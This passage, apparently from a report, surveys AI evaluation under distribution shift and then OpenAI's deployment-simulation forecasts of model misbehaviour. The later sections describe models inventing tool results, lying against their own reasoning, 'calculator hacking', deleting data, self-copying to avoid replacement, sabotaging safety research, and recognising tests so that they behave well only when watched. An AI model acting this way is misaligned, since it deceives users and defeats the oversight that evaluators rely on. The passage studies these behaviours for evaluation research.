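In a more recent study, *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) followed a system into use over nearly three years. They trained neural networks to work out which part of a mine a person was walking through, and in which direction, from magnetic readings taken with an ordinary smartphone. Satellite navigation does not work underground, but minerals in the rock distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place.

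Two people carried three phones along the galleries of an old silver mine in Germany on eleven walks. The researchers tested 112 designs for a network that identifies locations, training each design three times and holding out different data for testing each time. They measured precision, which is the share of the network's predictions of a particular location that were correct, averaged over 95 possible answers.

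| Data kept back for the test | Median precision |
|---|---|
| A random selection from the same walks | 0.992 |
| All recordings from one phone | 0.797 |
| A person absent from training, on a phone also absent from training | 0.532 |

Across the designs, the random test overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person, partly because the network read the signal in overlapping stretches, each up to 14 seconds long. At the most extreme setting, neighbouring stretches shared 99.86% of their measurements, so a random selection put near-copies of the test examples into the training data.

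The random test was also a poor guide to which design to use. The researchers compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The random test's ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking for a new phone and 0.30 with the ranking for a new person. Even these weak correlations depended on 16 designs that were given only the overall strength of the magnetic field and failed nearly everywhere. Without those designs, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11.

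One cause was the network's input data. For networks that already had detailed magnetic readings, adding the phone's tilt raised precision in the random test but usually lowered it with a new phone or person. The way someone holds a phone might help to identify a particular recording, but it would be misleading when somebody else carried the phone.

Results on the two stricter tests were much more closely correlated, at 0.89. The tests were not independent, because the one with a new person also used a new phone. Still, a developer who had tried the networks on a new phone would have had a fairly good idea of which designs would work for a new person.

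The researchers returned to the silver mine 34 months after the first walks, with the networks unchanged and a phone that had not existed when they trained them. The person carrying the phone was not in the training data either. In the original test with that person, median precision across 63 networks was 0.656 for the best type of input. On the return visit, it was 0.422 on the 42 answers that the team could still check, compared with 0.024 for guessing.

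Some of that drop may be measurement error. The location markers had been removed since the first visit, so the team reconstructed their positions from plans and landmarks. Counting a neighbouring section as correct raised the score to 0.636, though this looser rule would also raise the score for guessing. The researchers conclude only that a real change in the signals accounts for at most 23 points of the drop.

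The study also covers very few contexts. The return visit produced 60,709 measurements, but they all came from one person, one phone and two walks. The gap of 0.41 comes from a mine where only two people made the recordings. Someone who walked or held a phone differently could have had a much better or worse result.

### Whether a leaderboard predicts performance elsewhere

Companies often choose an AI agent from a leaderboard, a public ranking by average benchmark score. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that these rankings should be judged by how well they predict how agents will rank on tasks outside the benchmark. They call this predictive validity.

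They cite an analysis by Bandel and colleagues that compared rankings of agents across six benchmarks and found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores on each benchmark roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.32 means that when two agents are picked at random, the one that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.85, this happens about 83% of the time.

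Patel and colleagues also report on a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. In the planning part of the contest, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams, and the average hidden score was 11.3 points below the public one. In the part where agents carried out the work, the correlation was −0.13. But only 13 teams had both scores, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.45, so this result doesn't show that the public ranking was useless.

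The paper argues from existing studies, without new controlled experiments. It cites ImageNetV2 as a case of rankings deteriorating, although Recht and colleagues found that the models stayed in almost the same order. Its most useful contribution is a set of checks that could prove it wrong. Researchers could rank agents on tasks about chillers and see whether the order holds for hydraulic pumps, or reword each task without changing its meaning. If the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.85 or more in most of these checks, the worry about unstable rankings would be largely unfounded.

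Other evidence is more favourable to leaderboards. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. By the same calculation as before, a correlation of 0.73 means that the higher-scoring of two systems on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about 77% of the time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared eight agent benchmarks and found that predictions of the agents' order held up much better than predictions of their scores, as with ImageNetV2.

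But all of these figures compare one benchmark with another, not with a real workplace. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* adds that a score depends on both the model and its surrounding software, and a customer may well replace that software. A high correlation across many agents can also come mostly from the gap between strong and weak agents. The refund shop would probably be choosing among the top three, where the ranking is least informative.

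### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Some of the best-documented cases of systems performing worse in a new place come from medicine. A system for diagnosing cataracts was over 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several hospitals, according to the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. Such figures alone don't identify the cause, which may be the images, the patients, or the way people use the system. Each of these needs a different remedy.

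Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had problems with the images it received. In earlier tests on stored photographs, similar systems had agreed closely with eye specialists. Mukundan and colleagues argue that such results support the claim that a system can detect the disease in photographs, but that using it to decide which patients to refer requires further evidence from the clinics where it would be used.

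Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed work and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses at the clinics photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the pictures to the system, which was designed to reject any picture not clear enough to grade.

The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%. Many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken properly, which made the photographs worse. The system referred patients with rejected images to a specialist, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. For some patients, this meant a long journey. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

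Rejecting an unclear photograph is sensible, and Amodei and colleagues recommended this kind of caution for unfamiliar inputs. But a test on stored, usable photographs does not measure how often a busy clinic will fail to produce a usable one. The study was not designed to measure how accurately the system diagnosed the images it accepted, so it is not evidence that the diagnoses got worse.

### A sepsis alarm in a Michigan hospital

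Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, an electronic medical records company, provided hospitals with a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence about its accuracy.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what later happened in 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

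The researchers' main measure was the chance that the model would give a higher score to a random patient who developed sepsis than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing would get 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but they found 63%.

At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alarm in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those patients developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients for each real case. The model would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Some of the correct alarms would have been of little use because doctors had already begun treatment.

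Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic, and the hospital's patients may also have differed from those in Epic's development data. A model can predict sepsis well under one definition and poorly under another, so part of the gap is a form of concept shift. The study shows that the model worked poorly in Michigan by a reasonable definition, but it cannot separate the effect of the patients from that of the definition.

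Medical AI sometimes does well in practice. In a blog post, *The home field algorithm*, Evans describes a review by Chen, Li and Lin of 171 studies of medical AI models that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. On average, the models were right 81.7% of the time and human practitioners 77.8%. By Evans's account, that advantage depended almost entirely on whether the patients resembled those in the models' development data.

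### Chatbots and people with symptoms

In the third medical case, the models had enough medical knowledge to help, but the people using them got little benefit. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each read one or two of ten invented scenarios describing a patient's symptoms, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

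Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They collected 600 responses from each group.

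They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which made it possible to see where the information was lost.

| Responses with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

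The first loss occurred because participants did not always give the models the information they needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out important details in 16 of them. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

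The second loss occurred after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants were not much better than chance at picking out the correct ones, and 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average, and people using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, so the models' own knowledge was also a serious limitation for this decision.

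The usual tests would not have predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In some cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. Zhou and colleagues found much the same with simulated customers.

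The participants were not ill and were working from a written description. Someone in real pain might give more details, or might be too frightened to describe them clearly. The three models are also old by current standards. Newer ones may ask better questions and offer fewer wrong suggestions, but a higher exam score would be poor evidence of this. Finding out would require another trial with people.

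### From one drop to the next

Each of these studies measures a drop between particular settings, but someone about to install a system wants to know how it will perform in a setting nobody has studied. Suppose five shops try the refund agent and its accuracy falls by 2, 4, 5, 9 and 15 percentage points, an average of 7. If a sixth shop is the same kind of shop as the first five, its drop has a one-in-six chance of being the largest of the six.

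If the drops also follow a bell curve, a 95% range for the sixth shop is

7 ± 2.78 × 5.15 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 7 ± 15.7 points.

Here 5.15 is the standard deviation of the five drops, and 2.78 is the multiplier statisticians use for an estimate based on five values. The result at the sixth shop might therefore be anything from a gain of 9 points to a drop of 23. A trial in a hundred more shops would establish the average drop quite precisely, but if the shops continued to vary as much, the range for the next one would still be about 10 points either side of that average. The calculation does not apply to a different kind of shop, such as one that sells medicines instead of kettles.

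Researchers have tried to narrow the range by examining data from the new place before anyone has labelled it. *Distance metrics predict out of distribution performance of AI oncology models* (2025), a medical poster, compared images from different devices. The models tended to do worse the further the new images were from the training images, measured by how much one set would have to change to match the other. Accuracy estimates based on the model's own confidence also tracked how well the models did.

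These methods are least dependable when a model has learned an accidental cue. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a range of them and found that they failed on datasets where such a cue was strongly tied to the right answer, but worked much better on groups of images without that problem. This is probably because a model that relies on a cue remains confident after the cue has stopped being useful. The sixth shop could instead try a few weeks of shadow running and have its staff check a sample of the decisions.

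## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

A company that replaces one AI model with another has a record of people's real conversations and tasks with the old one, which developers call production traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this traffic to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

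### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The developers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
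4. The developers add any important discoveries to their list, fix the instructions for recognising each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

The refund shop could do this before upgrading its agent. The new version would write its own reply to, for example, an old message from a customer whose kettle had arrived broken, and the customer would never see that reply. This resembles shadow running, except that the shop already has the messages. In both cases, nobody learns how the customer would have answered the new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but their estimates did not improve much.

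Here X is the new model and Y is the old one, and X → Y means that X replies to conversations from Y's deployment. For a category of misbehaviour c, r_c(X → Y) is the share of those replies that contain it, and r_c(X) is the share of X's replies that contain it after people start using X. The first number is a forecast of the second. The error is the larger of the two divided by the smaller, so forecasts of half and double the true rate both have an error of 2.

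Before GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, 17.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies in real use contained hateful content. When GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's old conversations, the rate was 25.1 per 100,000, which served as the forecast. After release, the real rate was 39.0. The forecast correctly predicted an increase but was too low by a factor of about 1.6. Assuming no change would have given a rate too low by a factor of about 2.2. The forecast's error was fairly typical, since OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

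### Four releases and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study covered the versions of four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, that reason before answering. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information automatically. They also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results apply best to ordinary chat.

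A GPT-5 model graded every reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of prohibited content, such as help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before it first looked at the outcomes. The main results come from these new forecasts, which the team made after the model was in use.

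Here are six of the 20 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
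| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. The rate of false claims about tools rose threefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation's estimate of the new rate was within 5% of the true one. A forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have missed the rise.

### Whether a problem will grow or shrink

OpenAI already had a difficult-prompt test, made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three model changes. In 13 comparisons, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the difficult-prompt test did so in seven (54%). Three of the difficult-prompt test's six failures were on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test gave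 no direction. Across all 20 categories, the simulation's accuracy for changes of this size was 84%.

A developer cannot know before release which real rates will change that much, but can see how much each rate changes in simulation. Based on the published figures, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in ten of those. Across all 27, including many where the real rate barely changed, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the difficult prompts did so 16 times.

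Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and realised rates over 60 combinations of category and release, calculated on a log scale, where a change from 1 to 2 counts as much as one from 100 to 200. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

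### No overall gain over assuming that nothing changes

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this simple assumption, and the results did not support it. If K out of N real replies contain some misbehaviour and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores badly if it gave the actual count a very low probability. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better).

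Common kinds of misbehaviour have the most influence on this average. The simulation's large gain on tool results almost exactly cancelled its large loss on untrue statements, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall. Because so much depends on these three categories, the result could easily have been reversed. At one point it was, when the team mistakenly entered GPT-5.2's rate of untrue statements as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation appear better on average than the simple assumption, although the difference was not significant.

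The simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. This is unsurprising, because assuming no change is usually accurate when little changes. But it is hard to tell in advance which categories will change more. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was more accurate than the old rate in only four of them.

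The simulation did better in the comparison with the difficult prompts. The researchers converted each model's score on those prompts into an expected rate, using the scores and real rates of three earlier models. The simulation beat these estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers had found and corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation. The original forecasts of 6 March, the only ones they registered before release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

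### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. It is the best evidence for the audit in step 3, although its forecast was the least accurate.

When the researchers later used conversations with GPT-5 to simulate GPT-5.1's release, the audit found that ordinary requests were enough to trigger the behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before release, even though GPT-5 had not behaved this way in the original conversations.

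The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it more than tripled. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional errors of this size make the method less trustworthy for release decisions, because a surprising forecast might come from a fault in the simulation.

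The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no such kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples on average. This conclusion depends on the audit detecting every new kind of misbehaviour with at least ten examples, and the evidence that it does comes from one fairly common behaviour.

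### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own real conversations. In that run the messages were right, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the environment or from chance. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

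r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old messages, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can offset each other. For example, if old messages doubled a rate and the environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by chance.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old messages can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator hacking forecast, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. The researchers suspect that the main cause was an ordinary engineering problem, since they had run the model through different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to such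 differences because it depends on the browser tool.

Using old messages caused less error, presumably because people asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as they had asked GPT-5.2 a few weeks or months earlier. But the mix of requests does change over time. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of that weekly variation. The researchers had sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

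Developers can estimate the simulated environment's effect on measured rates before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 in simulation but 56.0 in use. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, which suggests a large improvement over GPT-5.2's rate in use but hardly any change from its simulated rate. GPT-5.4's rate in use was 63.4, slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, so comparing the two simulations gave a much closer forecast.

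In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI compared simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5 and predicted that the new model would make about 30% fewer false claims of having finished work. OpenAI could not use the same report to check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison. A forecast can be checked only if the developer keeps the original measuring procedure and uses it again after release.

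### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, many of which read or change files. It is often impractical to make exact copies of all the files and services the agent uses. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, such as deleted data or a leaked password.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model produce the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model worked much better when it had four kinds of help:

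- the record of the original task, so that a repeated command could have the same result, including a temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- access to network services that allowed reading but not changing anything

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated versions of a task and asked it to pick the real one. This judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A poor judge would also guess, so the team improved the judge's instructions as well as the simulator's over eight rounds.

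Better evidence comes from simulating GPT-5.4 on tasks it had already done, which produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This is the easiest case, however, because the record of the original task helps less when a new model takes a different approach, and developers need to know about those differences.

Later releases provide a partial check. Simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol showed more severe misbehaviour than simulations of GPT-5.5, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, monitoring showed a similar increase. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the simulation covered 54,218 tasks and produced 34 severe cases for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be chance, although Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. For both models, the judge mistook simulated tasks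 for real ones only about 42% of the time, so the simulation had become a little easier to spot.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private traffic, so others can't easily check these forecasts. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for allowing their chats to be published.

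GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 of these WildChat conversations. The average forecast error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These forecasts are weak, but they rely only on public conversations that were two or three years old.

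*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at close to its real rate, even though it could not have happened in the original chats. Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that involve tools or several steps, such as false claims of finished work, as in the others. Most WildChat conversations contain only one or two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting. WildChat could help an outside auditor estimate how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but it would be a poor basis for judging an agent that issues refunds.

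Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In the main study, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when this reasoning was hidden from the grader, but the difference could be due to chance.

### What old conversations leave out

Deployment simulation needs conversations from an earlier deployment, and the refund shop has none before it releases its first AI agent. The shop could replay messages that customers sent to its human staff, but people may write differently to a machine, and some will try tricks that they would not try on a person.

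Even a company with plenty of traffic has no record of requests that the old model could not handle. Suppose the shop's new agent can also change delivery addresses. Customers rarely asked the old agent to do this, and those who did soon learned that it couldn't. The sample therefore contains no fraudsters redirecting a stranger's parcel to a new address. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method copes with sudden jumps in a model's abilities. All four releases in their study were versions of the same chatbot.

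The sample is also likely to miss rare failures, as the earlier calculation for a fault that occurs in one in 10 million conversations showed. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. This would make better use of each simulated reply, but it would not reveal a failure that no old message can trigger.

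The grader's mistakes also affect the forecasts. If the grader misses subtle lies both before and after release, the predicted and realised rates will agree, but both will be too low. This could become a bigger problem because graders often rely on the chain of thought to recognise dishonesty, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain evidence of its misbehaviour.

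Some failures will be found only after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes looking for them in users' responses, since a user's next message often shows that something went wrong.

### Asking a model what it would do

Deployment simulation measures what a model does with a real request. Many published safety tests instead describe an imaginary situation and ask the model what it would do. TrustLLM, for example, tells a model that it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Choosing the second shows only that the model can recognise an obviously right answer.

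In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that using questionnaires to test safety depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model that behaves well in some situations will also behave well in others. The second is that a model's answers reflect how it will behave when connected to tools, memory and other software. They think this second assumption has been neglected.

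They give four reasons to doubt the second assumption, and one of their examples illustrates all of them. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at that company would have to notice the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, with nobody pointing out that it faced a moral choice. It would have no list of options, and copying itself would take a series of commands that might each look harmless. It would see the result of each command and could adjust its plan. Its software might also prompt it to reason, plan and remember in ways that the questionnaire did not.

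The refund agent has a more ordinary version of this problem. If its developers asked whether it would ever refund a customer twice, it would surely say no. Although that answer would be sincere in any sense that applies to a language model, it would be useless for predicting what the agent does when the payment service times out.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several experiments in support. In one, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when working as agents. In another, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks that required it to act. Models also change their answers when testers reword a question without changing its meaning, so some of their answers about what they would do must be false. Other evidence in the paper is less relevant, such as the finding that tools make models more capable,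 which does not necessarily make them less safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat.

One result suggests that artificial tests can still be informative. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and ranked them by how often another model found something wrong with their answers. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that places models in invented scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Petri's scenarios unfold over many turns, so this result does not directly rebut the critique of questionnaires. Sheahan and Carroll add that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, and provide little information about rare and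 serious ones.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose checking a safety test on models trained to misbehave. If the test cannot detect a known fault, its good results mean little. Researchers could check deployment simulation the same way, by training several models with different hidden faults, some common and some rare, and counting how many the audit finds in simulated conversations.

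## Models that can tell a test from real use

If the refund agent struggles with emails from an unfamiliar courier, its developers can add emails from more couriers to the test. This doesn't work if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested.

Shops have a similar problem with mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and report on the service. A clerk who recognizes a mystery shopper may be friendlier to her than to other customers. If the owner sent more mystery shoppers who were just as easy to recognize, he would learn more precisely how the clerk treats mystery shoppers, but he still wouldn't know how the clerk treats everyone else.

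Let t be the share of test conversations that a model takes for tests, and u the share of conversations in real use that it takes for tests. Its failure rate is f₁ when it takes a conversation for a test and f₂ when it takes one for real. If tests and real conversations are otherwise alike, then

failure rate in testing = t f₁ + (1 − t) f₂

failure rate in use = u f₁ + (1 − u) f₂

and the second exceeds the first by

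(t − u)(f₂ − f₁).

Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of the tickets it classifies as tests and 5% of those it classifies as real. Suppose also that it classifies 99% of test tickets correctly and mistakes 5% of real tickets for tests. The developers will measure a failure rate of 1.04%, while customers will experience a rate of 4.8%. Testing the agent on a million more scripted tickets would make the developers' estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 4.8%.

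*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves more generally that the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use depends on how much information about the setting reaches the internal activity that drives its decisions. Without that information, the model cannot behave differently, but if any of it gets through, a finite set of good test results cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only in tests.

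### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to distinguish a test from real use when asked, even if it did not make that distinction during the task. It may also flag a likely test in its output and then behave as it would in real use. Researchers need different methods to measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, whether it does so unprompted, and whether its behavior changes.

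To measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, researchers show it finished transcripts and ask which came from tests. They can ask at the end of a single conversation or show two transcripts side by side. They also need transcripts from real use, because without them a model that called everything a test would get every answer right. This method measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, but a model that can do so may not look for one while it is working.

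To count how often a model remarks, unprompted, on being in a test, researchers use a second model to search its reasoning and replies, then check some of the results themselves. The count misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized".

To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to run an experiment that changes whether the model recognises the test while keeping the task the same.

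### Exam questions and everyday conversations

Much of the later work builds on *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025). According to Santos-Grueiro, they found that models could tell tests from real interactions well above chance across a range of tasks and ways of asking, even after the researchers removed explicit labels.

Williams and colleagues made similar measurements on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, comparing its real ChatGPT conversations with six kinds of traditional test. Two were alignment tests, which give a model opportunities to scheme or cheat on a task, and four measured capabilities such as mathematics and programming. The team also counted "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process, such as how a grader will judge the answer.

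| Measure | Real use | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% | None found |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84% or more |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read each transcript afresh. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real-use transcripts it mistook for tests seemed to come from people casually trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments.

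The detector recognised nearly every alignment test, but GPT-5.2 mentioned a test in its own reasoning in at most 27% of cases. With the detector's rates, the refund agent's test in the example would understate its real failure rate by about 3.7 percentage points, compared with only 1.1 points with the highest rate of mentions. The formula needs the rate at which the model took the situation for a test while it was working, which neither rate measures exactly.

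In deployment simulation, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so the detector labelled at most about 14% of these transcripts as tests. That would reduce the refund agent's hidden failures to about a third of a percentage point. But GPT-5.2 was replying in its own old conversations, which is the easiest case. A new model might notice that another model wrote the earlier replies.

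### Clues in the task and clues in the environment

Developers can easily rename a file that reveals a test, but the problem is harder when the request itself is the clue. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tried to separate these two kinds of clue in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

The team tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They used Anthropic's Petri, in which a second language model plays the user and writes the tools' responses. Because Petri's scenarios could be unrealistic, the team added a copy of the tools and instructions that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses.

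They then collected three sets of transcripts:

- real Claude Code sessions from the institute's own staff
- tasks summarised from those sessions and run again in the simulated environment
- sabotage scenarios run in the simulated environment

The real sessions and their re-runs involve the same tasks, so a model that can tell them apart must be using clues in the environment. If it finds the sabotage scenarios easier to spot than the re-runs, the extra clues come from the task.

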